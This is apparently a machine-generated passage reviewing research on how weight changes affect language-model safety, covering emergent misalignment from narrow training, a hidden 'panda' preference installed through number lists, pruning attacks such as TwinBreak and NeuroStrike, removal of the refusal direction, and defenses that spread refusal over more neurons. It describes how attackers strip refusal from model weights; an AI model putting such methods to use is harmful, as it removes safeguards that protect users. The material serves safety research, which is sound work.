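Nadaf's measurements better show how a training step differs from a random one. In Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf found the direction in weight space that most quickly makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine similarity of 0.0192 with this direction, compared with 0.0000029 for a random step. For a small change, a random step would have to be about 6,600 times as long as the training step to have the same effect.

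But the first step on ordinary chat data had an even higher similarity, 0.0233. Training on any real text apparently moves the model along this direction far more than a random change does, so the similarity cannot explain why bad data in particular causes misalignment. Presenting the same insecure code as teaching material reduced the first step's effect by only about 7%. After full training runs, the model trained on the teaching version was no less misaligned, although Betley and colleagues had found that this framing largely prevented misalignment.

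### Whether the broad change is the easy one to learn

A model could learn to give bad medical advice and stay well behaved otherwise. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argued that training tends to miss this narrow solution because a broadly misaligned one fits the data with a lower loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run that had better general alignment with a similar or lower training loss.

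Drake and Eberstadt's full training on insecure code is a counterexample. The fully trained model wrote insecure code more often than the models with rank-one adapters, but showed almost no broad misalignment. Which solution is easier to reach therefore depends on the data and the training method.

A broad disposition might also spread easily if the model could move toward it without degrading its other behavior. Nadaf looked for such flat directions among eight weight directions shared by three misaligned models, and found none. The eight directions had about seven times the total curvature of eight random ones. This is far too little to make random noise dangerous through those directions alone, because the noise is spread over billions of others. However, Nadaf measured the curvature at the original weights, so the result does not show whether a broadly misaligned model withstands noise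 better than a narrowly misaligned one.

### One shared direction or several

If one direction controlled all emergent misalignment, the target would be similar to the one in the simplest account of refusal. Nadaf found a small set of activation directions in the original model that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing them throughout training on bad data lowered the rate of misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model, without training on bad data, produced up to 45.4% misaligned replies, at least 98% of them coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned replies.

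Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so these results are weaker evidence about safety than they look. Each random control used only one draw, so it cannot show how often a random direction would cause harm.

Other experiments suggest that there are several misalignment directions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several trained models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt found more overlap between code and medicine, 0.27 after correcting for directions in which all activations vary a lot, but little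 between most other pairs.

The effect is also limited in breadth. Li and colleagues found that the further a prompt's activations lay from the training data, the less harmful the replies tended to be after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data, but not its content, cut misalignment by about half on average. The target for broad misalignment thus seems to consist of several partly related directions, and the training data determines which ones a model moves along.

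### A hidden preference under random errors

Training can also install a trait through data that never mentions it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer pandas and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained two "student" models on those lists, and two controls on lists from a copy with no such instruction. When asked for their favorite animal, the students answered "panda" with an average probability of 54.5%, compared with 17.3% for the controls.

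Masud and Shefa rounded these models to 4 bits with two methods, HQQ and NF4, whose errors differ in size by only about 4%. They also applied much the same controls to the HQQ errors as Kaya did in the study of compliance:

| Change to the weights | Students answering "panda" | Controls answering "panda" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 17.3% |
| HQQ rounding | 68.4% | 17.5% |
| HQQ error reversed | 45.3% | 11.8% |
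| HQQ error shuffled, four draws | 48.8%, 25.5%, 73.5%, 36.1% | 10.8%, 16.7%, 15.8%, 10.2% |
| NF4 rounding | 28.7% | 18.1% |

Three draws of Gaussian noise with the same length as the HQQ error in each layer lowered the students' figures by 1 to 2, 6 to 9, and 20 to 22 percentage points.

Masud and Shefa conclude that the arrangement of the errors, not their size, decides whether the preference grows or shrinks. The random draws support this, but neither rounding method's shift seems unusual among them. The seven draws changed the preference by −9 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. HQQ's shift of +14 and NF4's of −26 both lie within the range of the random results. An eighth random draw would have about a one in five chance of landing at least as far from the average as HQQ did.

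This spread is about three times as large as the one in Llama's compliance with jailbreaks, although the two studies measured very different things. As with compliance, reversing the error reversed the shift. The probability also started at about 55%, so it could rise or fall.

The same random changes easily altered the strength of the preference once it existed, but they did not create it in the original model. Under the four shuffles, that model's probability of answering "panda" was between 7.5% and 18.4%, close to or below where it started. The training that created the preference changed the weights by a length of only about 5.7. If a typical weight is about 0.02, that is a relative size of roughly 0.4%, while rounding to 4 bits typically changes the weights by about 9%. So the random changes were some 25 times as long as the trained one.

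Rounding left more than 99% of the trained change intact along its original direction, as expected, because rounding error has almost no component along any given direction. The preference must therefore also depend on weights that training did not alter. Training had never changed the output layer, yet rounding that layer alone to 3 bits lowered the students' figures to about 42%. The target for disturbing a trait can thus be much larger than the change that installed it.

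A preference learned openly was more stable. Masud and Shefa trained other students on text that mentioned pandas, stopping once these students answered "panda" about as often as the first ones. The strength of this preference, relative to the controls, varied about five times less between rounding methods than that of the hidden preference, but only about 2.5 times less when they reversed and shuffled the HQQ errors. The open training took 9 steps and the hidden training took 342, so the difference in stability may come from the size of the trained change. Masud and Shefa acknowledge this, and that a harmless preference is weak evidence about harmful traits.

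### Which traits have a measured target

Factual sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief, has the smallest reported set of weights. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) set 1,000 weights, about one in 10 million, to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models gave in to users less often and kept most of their general ability, but they also became less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights the team identified for that useful behavior were also in the sycophancy set.

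Shapira and colleagues chose the figure of 1,000 in advance, so it is not a measured boundary. The intervention also had no consistent effect on other kinds of sycophancy, such as overpraising a user's work.

*H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of neurons are enough to predict when a model will make up an answer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirms that suppressing such neurons changes accuracy more than suppressing random ones does. But the search picks a few representatives from larger groups that behave alike, and no neuron was selected on all three sets of questions, so the true target is probably larger than the number of neurons selected.

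| Trait | Evidence about its target | Test with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Counts of weights and directions; width of the safety basin | Noise, shuffled errors and random removal |
| Broad misalignment | A sparse set of weights; several activation directions | Random removal and random directions, but not weight noise |
| Factual sycophancy | 1,000 weights, chosen in advance | Random removal |
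| Hallucination | Under 0.1% of neurons | Suppression of random neurons |
| Hidden panda preference | No count | Seven random errors |
| Deception and long-term goals | None | None |

The last row is a serious gap, because a model could refuse every harmful request and still deceive its users or pursue a goal they do not share. The closest evidence is that the random hardware faults described earlier made one recent model take harmful actions more often. That test measured the models' actions, so it does not show whether the faults changed their goals or only their judgment.

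## Spreading safety over more weights

Training can teach a model to keep refusing after it loses the neurons its refusals depended on. In four small models, this more than halved the harm done by a pruning attack. It is less clear that the training creates independent backups, because in a fifth model, trained by a related method, removing a single direction from the activations still produced harmful replies to 289 of 313 requests.

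### Extra parts and spare copies

Spreading refusal over more weights can make it more or less likely to fail, depending on whether the added weights are required or redundant. Suppose a random change disables each part of the refusal mechanism independently with probability 0.1. If refusal depends on one part, it fails 10% of the time. If it needs three parts, it fails when any one of them does, with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the three parts are copies and one is enough, it fails only when all three do, with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%.

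Two spare copies make random failure 100 times rarer, but someone who can find the copies needs only about three times the work to disable all three.

Most of this benefit disappears if the copies share a component, such as the one that recognizes a harmful request. Suppose each copy still fails 10% of the time, but a random change disables the shared component 2% of the time. All three copies then fail together about 2% of the time, about 20 times as often as independent copies would.

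| Arrangement | Chance that a random change stops refusal | Parts an attacker must disable |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 10% | 1 |
| Three parts, all needed | 27% | 1 |
| Three independent copies | 0.1% | 3 |
| Three copies with a shared component | 2% | 1 |

These figures apply to changes in a few places, such as bit flips. Noise in every weight damages all the copies at once, and near the edge of the safety basin most random draws of the noise do similar damage, so equally strong copies would tend to fail at about the same noise level. Copies could still help if their signals add up, because three copies would then give three times the signal but only √3 times the noise, and the model could tolerate about 1.7 times as much noise.

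### Training without the neurons that refusal depends on

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, trained four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse without their most safety-critical neurons (whole units, not single weights). They worked on the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights between models and also located refusal mainly in these layers.

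Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found the neurons with TwinBreak, a published attack that compares activations on pairs of nearly identical harmful and harmless prompts. In each of five rounds, TwinBreak removes the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activations differ most. They froze the neurons it identified and switched them off in stages, starting with the most important, while training the rest of the model to prefer safe replies over harmful ones. By the end, the model had to refuse without any of these neurons, which they then switched back on.

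One attack on the trained models reran the whole search to find any new safety-critical neurons. A judge scored replies to 313 harmful requests from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal or a useless answer. Two other attacks were NeuroStrike, which finds neurons differently, and removal of the refusal direction.

| Model | TwinBreak, before and after training | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
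| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The trained models lost little utility. Their scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by between −3.7 and +3.0 points, and their TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points. The models refused at most 4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. This figure may be too low, because the training data included other requests from the same test.

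Part of the improvement came from the training itself rather than from spreading. In Gemma, the same training with no neurons switched off lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, about 40% of the full improvement. Switching off random neurons gave 0.50, and switching off all the listed neurons at the start gave 0.38. Both the choice of neurons and switching them off gradually therefore mattered, at least in this model.

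The training also made jailbreak prompts less effective. Their average success rate across ten ways of rewording harmful requests fell from 42–69% to 13–33%, although the training data contained no such prompts. The models may be refusing by a wider margin. On Yang and Rifkin's threshold account, a wider margin alone would make the target smaller, even if refusal depended on the same number of weights.

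Tripling the number of pruning rounds, which removed 15% of the neurons, raised the TwinBreak scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. This suggests that refusal no longer depends on a small set of neurons that the attack can find. But a model that produces gibberish also scores near zero, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko do not report how well the models worked after this pruning.

They acknowledge that they did not measure how widely safety is spread. Resistance to one search is weak evidence that it is spread widely, because another search may succeed. For example, Circuit Breaker, an earlier defense, held TwinBreak to 0.16 in Llama 3 8B, but NeuroStrike still reached 0.79.

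### How much comes from spreading

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, switched off the 8,000 neurons that most supported refusal and a random 15% of the others during training. Before this training, their strongest pruning attack made Qwen 2.5 7B give harmful replies to 279 of 313 requests. Afterward, the same attack produced 9 harmful replies. The pruned model still did well on ordinary questions, so general damage from pruning does not explain its refusals.

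Much of the improvement here also came from ordinary training. Fine-tuning without switching any neurons off left between 21 and 38 harmful replies, so the switching accounts for at most about a tenth of the improvement. But the kind of training matters a lot, since a different form of safety training left 245 harmful replies.

During training, *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) switches off the neurons that refusal depends on, and it updates the list of these neurons every 200 steps. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced NeuroStrike's success rate from 81–89% to 2–4%. With a fixed list, the rate in the Llama model was 29% instead of 4%. Apparently, unless training keeps switching off the current neurons, refusal becomes concentrated in a new set that an attacker can find. The defense lowered accuracy on the tasks the models were learning by 1 to 7 points.

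Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that their method reduces the risk from pruning, but it models the wrong arrangement. They assume that an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons independently with probability a, and that exploiting one is enough. The attack then succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − a)ˢ

This probability increases with s, so spreading refusal over more neurons would make the model easier to attack. With independent backups, the probability would be aˢ, which falls as s grows. The improvement in the proof comes from assuming that the attacker can't reach the neurons switched off in training, but the released model uses those neurons again.

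### Whether the copies fail together

Xie and colleagues have the most direct evidence of backups. They repeatedly removed the neurons that currently mattered most for refusal in their trained Qwen model. Each time, different neurons in other layers became the most important, and the model still refused after two rounds of removal.

Yet these backups share a weakness. Removing the refusal direction from the same model produced harmful replies to 289 requests, compared with 299 before the training. Although refusal in this model rests on more neurons after the training, it apparently does not rest on more directions. Each neuron in these layers adds its own vector to the residual stream. If many of these vectors point partly along the refusal direction, the neurons can replace one another when an attacker deletes a few, but one rank-one change to each matrix still removes all their contributions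 along that direction.

In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the number of harmful replies after removing the direction fell from 133 to 17, though ordinary safety training had already lowered it to 55. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's models also withstood this attack much better after training. Some trained models may therefore refuse through several directions, or the standard method may no longer find the best direction to remove.

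Wollschläger and colleagues' stricter search, which looks for directions that do not affect one another, could settle this. If each direction is a complete backup for the others, removing them should have little effect until the last one is gone. Nobody has yet reported running this search on a model trained to spread refusal.

Backups should help most against random damage, but none of the three teams reports testing this. One could flip random bits many times in the original and trained models and compare how often refusal fails. Failures should be far rarer in the trained model if its backups are independent, but only somewhat rarer if they share a component.

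Backups may also do little against fine-tuning, which could weaken every copy at once. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude it from their tests.

### Making the surroundings flatter

A model can also become more tolerant of random changes without spreading refusal at all. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues first measured how much several changes weaken safety in Llama 3 8B. They judged replies to HarmBench requests with two classifiers and measured average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks:

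| Change | Attack success, HarmBench classifier | Attack success, Llama Guard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 8.3% | 67.8% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 21.0% | 18.3% | 65.3% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 25.7% | 37.0% | 56.0% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 64.9% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 59.9% |
| Activation noise, 8% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 60.6% |
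| Activation noise, 10% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 56.9% |

Level 1 presumably means noise of 0.001 per weight, since noise of 1 would destroy the model. Weight noise lowered accuracy as well as safety, which is consistent with the small-target hypothesis. Rounding the weights reduced safety more than noise did, and accuracy less. In Qwen2 7B, however, rounding lowered the attack success rate from 29.7% to 27.7%.

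The classifiers can disagree badly when a model can no longer produce sensible text. This happened to Qwen2 after rounding both weights and activations. The attack success rate against it was 0% by the HarmBench classifier, 72% by Llama Guard, and 100% when every reply without a standard refusal counted as a success.

To make safety more tolerant, Liu and colleagues used zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to change the weights without computing a gradient. It draws a random direction v, measures the loss f a small distance β either way along it, and moves the weights θ toward the lower side:

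change in θ = −η × [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β × v

Here η is the step size. On average, these steps reduce the loss averaged over random noise around the weights, which for small β is approximately

f(θ) + ½β² × (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

Training can lower the second term by reducing the curvature along sensitive directions. This flattens the region around the weights, but the number of directions that matter, and therefore the size of the target, can stay the same.

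Spreading can have the opposite effect. Suppose refusal moves from 100 directions with curvature 10 to 1,000 directions with curvature 1. The curvatures still sum to 1,000, so by Springer and colleagues' rule a random change does as much harm as before. The worst targeted change of the same length does a tenth as much harm as it did before.

Liu and colleagues' evidence that zeroth-order steps help is thin. They began with 100 steps of ordinary safety training, which lowered HarmBench attack success from 16.7% to 12.0% under level 2 noise and from 21.0% to 9.0% after 4-bit rounding of the weights. Adding ten zeroth-order steps on all layers left attack success under noise at 12.0%. Ten steps on selected layers lowered it to 10.7%, but all three ways of choosing the layers gave the same result, so the gain may come from something else those versions shared, such as the number format of the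 saved weights.

Differences after rounding are also hard to attribute to the method. Attack success rates across the versions ranged from 6.7% to 7.0% before rounding, and from 6.7% to 13.7% after Liu and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits. As in Kaya's experiment, each version's rounding error may act like a separate random draw.

The layers that matter for pruning differed from those most sensitive to noise and rounding. In Llama, the gradient-based score that Wei and colleagues used for pruning picked out layers 13 to 16, while direct tests of sensitivity picked out layers 12, 24, 29 and 31. Training a model to stay safe after pruning may therefore not help it stay safe when noise is added to its weights.

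## What the cases imply for the distribution of alignment effects

Small random changes to a chat model's weights have almost no effect on requests it refuses firmly. On borderline requests, they seem to cause refusal about as often as compliance. As the changes grow, the average effect moves toward harm. This distribution of effects does not cover targeted changes or fine-tuning, because their directions are not random. It also depends on the test prompts, so the same model can appear unaffected by random changes on one set of prompts and unstable on another.

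### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Kind of change | Relative size | Measure of the target | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting safety-critical weights | Targeted | About 17% | About 3% of weights | Attack success rises from near zero to above 90% |
| Removing the refusal direction | Targeted | About 1.6% of each matrix | One to five activation directions | Attack success reaches 61% to 80% without a system prompt |
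| Gaussian noise in every weight | Random | 25% to 50% at the edge of the basin | Width of the safety basin | Little change inside the basin, near-total loss outside |
| Rounding to 4 bits | Incidental | About 9% | Slope of the compliance rate | Often several points in either direction, with much larger losses in some copies |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Incidental | Rarely reported | Overlap of the update with sensitive directions | From no change to a rise of about 70 points in attack success |
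| Narrow training on bad advice or code | Incidental | Rarely reported | Several activation directions | From almost no misaligned replies to about 28% |
| Training refusal to survive pruning | Protective | Not reported | Neurons a pruning attack must find | Harm from pruning falls by more than half |

In the cases where the size of the weight change is known, its direction matters more than its size. Removing the refusal direction is the smallest of the four changes, but it does far more harm than rounding the weights.

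The cases differ most in the sign of the effect. Targeted deletions make models less safe, while rounding can raise or lower compliance. The measures of target size also have different units, so a percentage of weights cannot be ranked against a number of activation directions.

### When slope or curvature dominates

The expansion that described scaled rounding errors also applies to random changes. Let harm be any measure that rises when a model behaves worse. For a small change Δ to the weights,

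change in harm ≈ g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where g is again the slope and H the curvature. If Δ is independent Gaussian noise of size s on every weight, the two terms behave differently:

- The slope term averages zero and has a standard deviation of s‖g‖.
- The curvature term averages ½s² Tr(H) and has a standard deviation of s²√(Tr(H²)/2).

The slope therefore dominates for small changes, unless the model starts at an exact optimum, and the curvature dominates for larger ones. The average shift from curvature equals the typical effect of the slope when s = 2‖g‖/Tr(H).

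If the curvature term varies little between draws, the share of random changes that make the model safer is about

Φ(−s Tr(H) / 2‖g‖)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This share is close to half for very small changes, 16% at the crossover size and 2% at twice that size. The geneticist Ronald Fisher described the same pattern in 1930. In his model of adaptation, a very small mutation has nearly an even chance of being beneficial, and a large one has almost none.

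Rounding affected Qwen2.5-3B's compliance mostly through the slope and its loss on ordinary replies mostly through curvature, as it did in Llama-3.2-3B. For the rate of harmful replies after a forced start, Kaya's results with the real and reversed errors give a slope part of 4.6 percentage points and a curvature part of 1.6 points. For the loss on ordinary replies, the slope part is 0.007 per token and the curvature part is 0.138.

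The quadratic rule can hold over a wide range of error sizes, but not in every model. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) reports that mismatch grew with the square of the error's scale over a 16-fold range in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B, one main prediction held in only four of six tests, and a single block of weights accounted for 99% of the gap.

### The same average with different spreads

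Suppose the slope is zero and harm depends on d directions, each with curvature λ. The average harm is ½s²dλ, so one direction with curvature 1,000 gives the same average as 1,000 directions with curvature 1. The standard deviation is √(2/d) times the average, or 141% of the average for one direction and about 4.5% for 1,000.

With one direction, about a quarter of draws do less than a tenth of the average harm, and about 1 in 22 do more than four times the average. With 1,000 directions, about 97% of draws fall within 10% of the average. If a study reports only the mean over a few draws, readers cannot tell which case applies, and the difference matters a lot to a developer worried about rare failures.

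The slope term alone can cause a wide spread between draws, even in a model with thousands of sensitive directions, so a wide spread is not proof that only a few directions matter.

Reversing each random draw would distinguish between the two explanations, because averaging the effects of Δ and −Δ cancels the slope term and leaves only the spread due to curvature. Kaya reversed the real rounding errors but not the random draws, as did Masud and Shefa in the panda experiment, so we can't tell from their results how many directions contribute to the curvature.

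### How the choice of test shapes the result

A model's decision to refuse has a margin, which measures how far it is from complying. If a weight change adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to a margin m, the decision flips with probability

Φ(−z), where z = |m|/σ

If a model refuses 100 harmful requests, all at z = 3, about 0.14 of those refusals are expected to flip to compliance. At z = 1, the expected number is about 16. Every flip is toward harm because the model already refuses every request. This is a ceiling effect, in which a near-perfect starting score hides any improvement.

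The same model quantifies the sharp edge of the safety basin. Doubling the noise reduces z from 3 to 1.5 and raises the expected number of flips from 0.14 to about 7, a 50-fold increase. But noise with mean zero cannot flip more than half of the requests on average. If nearly all refusals disappear outside the basin, the noise must also shift the margins toward compliance, or damage the network so badly that the margin no longer describes its behavior.

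Now suppose a model refuses 50 requests and complies with 50, all at z = 1. About eight requests in each group flip, so the compliance rate hardly changes even though the model now responds differently to about 16 requests.

The model also fits the finding that slight noise stops many jailbreak prompts, if those prompts succeed only by small margins. Noise would stop about three of ten successful jailbreaks at z = 0.5, while an average of about 0.1 of 90 firm refusals at z = 3 would fail.

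These figures are averages over draws. One weight change affects every request, so the flips need not be independent. For 100 requests at z = 1, independent flips would total 16, give or take about four. If all the margins moved together, all 100 requests would flip in 16% of draws and none in the rest. In Kaya's random draws in Llama-3.2-3B, the number of flips varied more than it would if flips were independent, which suggests that a weight change partly moves many margins together.

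*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) makes a related argument about rounding the activations a model stores while generating text. If one layer determines refusal, different requests should have similar margins and refusal should fail suddenly. If several independent layers contribute, the margins vary more and refusal fails gradually.

This conclusion depends on what one holds constant. If each added layer also adds to the average margin, the average grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the spread grows only with the square root of that number. Refusal would then fail more suddenly, relative to the amount of noise needed to break it.

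### Evidence that close decisions flip first

The best test of the margin model comes from reward models. Shewale and colleagues measured σ from the scores before and after 4-bit rounding, without fitting it to the flips. In all 30 combinations of model and rounding method, 89% to 100% of flips were in decisions with z below 2. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in every combination, typically by 20% to 45%.

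The formula did worse for chat models acting as judges. In one case it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did. Even for reward models, the flip rate measured on a sample of 200 problems was a better predictor of the rate on new problems, with an average error of 1.0 percentage points compared with 2.4 for the formula. The margin predicts well which decisions will flip, but it is less reliable for predicting how many.

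Larger models had fewer close decisions. With one rounding method, the share of decisions with z below 2 fell from 24.9% in a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model to 7.0% in an 8-billion-parameter one. If refusal behaves similarly, random changes of a given relative size should flip fewer refusals in larger models.

The balance of flips also depends on how many decisions were right before rounding. Among close decisions in the smallest reward model, wrong ones flipped about twice as often as right ones (30.7% compared with 16.1%). Yet on the main benchmark, rounding turned 258 right decisions wrong and only 110 wrong ones right, because the model started with many more right decisions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) similarly found that language models' wrong answers have smaller margins, which helps balance the flips in the two directions.

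Near ties flip almost exactly as often as the formula predicts. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined about 200,000 choices by two models that can fill in several words at once. When the margin was below 0.1, rounding flipped 47% of one model's choices and 51% of the other's.

The measured effect of a weight change can depend as much on the test as on the model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports experiments with a 421-million-parameter model that picks one option from a list. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on questions like those in its training, and 21.4% on public benchmarks, where its median margin was 0.7 instead of 5.7. Of the 171 decisions that changed on the benchmarks, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong answer to another.

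There is less direct evidence for safety behavior. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that up to 21% of responses could switch between biased and unbiased without changing the overall score. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

*QuantiBias* (2026) reports that refusal stayed intact at lower precision while bias in open-ended writing got worse. It suggests that models refuse by a wide margin but avoid volunteering stereotypes by only a narrow one, because developers never trained them directly to avoid doing so. This explanation fits the results, but the paper does not claim to prove it.

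### Whether rounding shrinks margins

*Sirius-Tiamat* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) gives a different account. It reports that, in 16 language models, rounding turns a margin m into roughly cm + b, with c usually below 1. On this view, rounding mainly makes a model less decisive.

Shrinkage alone flips no decisions, because cm has the same sign as m, but it makes them easier for noise to flip. If c is 0.6 and the noise stays the same, a refusal at z = 3 moves to z = 1.8, and the expected number of flips per 100 requests rises from 0.14 to about 3.6. Shrinkage scales the margins of refusals and compliant replies by the same factor, so it favors neither. However, a test of firmly refused requests would again record only harm.

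The evidence for shrinkage is mixed. In the option-picking model, c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, but b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, and the noise increased. So rounding lowered large and small margins by about the same amount. Part of this drop may arise because the margin compares the original choice with its strongest alternative. With many options, noise will often raise at least one alternative.

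Shewale and colleagues found shrinkage with one rounding method, but accounting for it improved predictions in only 17 of their 30 combinations, little better than chance.

Kaya provides an indirect test for refusal. If rounding shrinks margins, repeated random samples from the rounded model should differ more often in whether they comply. The variance of the compliance label for each prompt rose from 0.075 to 0.103 in Qwen2.5-3B. It also rose in Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.091 to 0.101, but that rise was within sampling error. The Qwen result is ambiguous because the rounded model also complied more often, which could raise the variance even if margins did not shrink.

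### Tasks that random changes often improve

Random weight changes seem much more beneficial in *Neural Thickets* (March 2026). Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that a random change raises a model's score on a task by at least a chosen amount. They added Gaussian noise of 0.005 to every weight in Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes.

| Task | Smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) | Largest model (32 billion) |
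|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown, a number puzzle | 8% | 60% |

The figures are the share of 500 random changes that matched or beat the original model. The share that raised accuracy by at least 5% also grew steadily with model size. Gan and Isola call a region with many such improvements a thicket.

The improvements are usually specialized. Across seven tasks in mathematics, coding, writing and chemistry, the weight changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Some gains were also superficial. Gan and Isola combined the answers of 50 selected versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics questions. On 19.0% of the questions, the gain came from better formatting, and on 12.3% it came from correctly answering a question the original model had got wrong.

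The slope term explains why improvements can be common. Pretraining lowers the average loss over many kinds of text, so the average slope should be near zero, but individual tasks can still have nonzero slopes that cancel one another. A small random change then improves performance on each of these tasks about half the time. In the smallest model, curvature presumably outweighs the slope at this noise level, so almost every change does damage.

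A slope alone would give a share of about half, so it cannot explain shares as high as 60% and 64% in a sample of 500. Ties may contribute, since they count as successes. Gan and Isola also describe large models as sitting in a valley of accuracy on each task, where accuracy is higher at nearby weights. In the expansion, this means the curvature term lowers harm on average instead of raising it.

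### Why useful changes are easy to find

One explanation, proposed by Gröger, Wen and Brbić in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026), is that a pretrained model already contains many skills and needs only a push to use one. Their evidence is an adapter that adds one fixed vector to the activations after each layer, whatever the input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, it raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, within 0.1 points of a standard low-rank adapter.

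They call the range of pushes that produce a behavior its actualizing region. For nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language or format, a push rotated by up to 50° typically kept at least half its effect. On their account, random weight changes produce improvements by landing in these regions, so wider regions should lead to more improvements.

The results partly support this. In the eight models where random search improved at least one of the nine behaviors, region size and the density of improvements had a rank correlation of 0.43. Across all 18 models, the search improved none of the behaviors with regions in the narrowest quarter and 17% of those with regions in the widest quarter.

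A random change is very unlikely to land within 50° of a particular push. An adapter with random weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with the trained push, which is an angle of about 86°. It is more plausible that a small component in the right direction is enough to outperform the original model, even if it produces far less than half the effect of training. The wide regions may belong to behaviors that respond strongly to a small push.

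### Whether safety has thickets

Nobody seems to have measured how often random changes improve refusal in this way. Gan and Isola's tests cover reasoning, coding, writing, chemistry and questions about images, and Gröger and colleagues' nine behaviors do not include refusal either.

On plainly harmful requests, thickets are unlikely because most chat models have almost no room to improve. Gan and Isola found a similar limit in a small network trained only to continue straight lines. The network already did this almost perfectly, and no random change to its weights helped.

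Weight changes have more room to alter compliance on borderline requests. Of Kaya's 12 random draws in two models, five lowered compliance with harmful or jailbreak prompts. That result is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 72%, so it provides little information about the density of such changes.

Searching for random weight changes that improve another skill, such as mathematics, could also weaken a model's refusals without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues found no change in the safety of Qwen 2.5 7B with noise of up to 0.001 per weight, but Gan and Isola used 0.005. Selecting for mathematics would not reliably prevent the damage, since changes that help one task often hurt another.

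A direct test would sample at least 100 random weight changes at each of several sizes, enough to estimate the share that improve safety to within about 10 percentage points. It would need borderline harmful requests to measure compliance and similarly worded harmless ones to detect excessive refusal. Retesting every change on new prompts would show which gains were real, and applying each change with its sign reversed would show how much of the effect came from the slope of the safety measure at the original weights.
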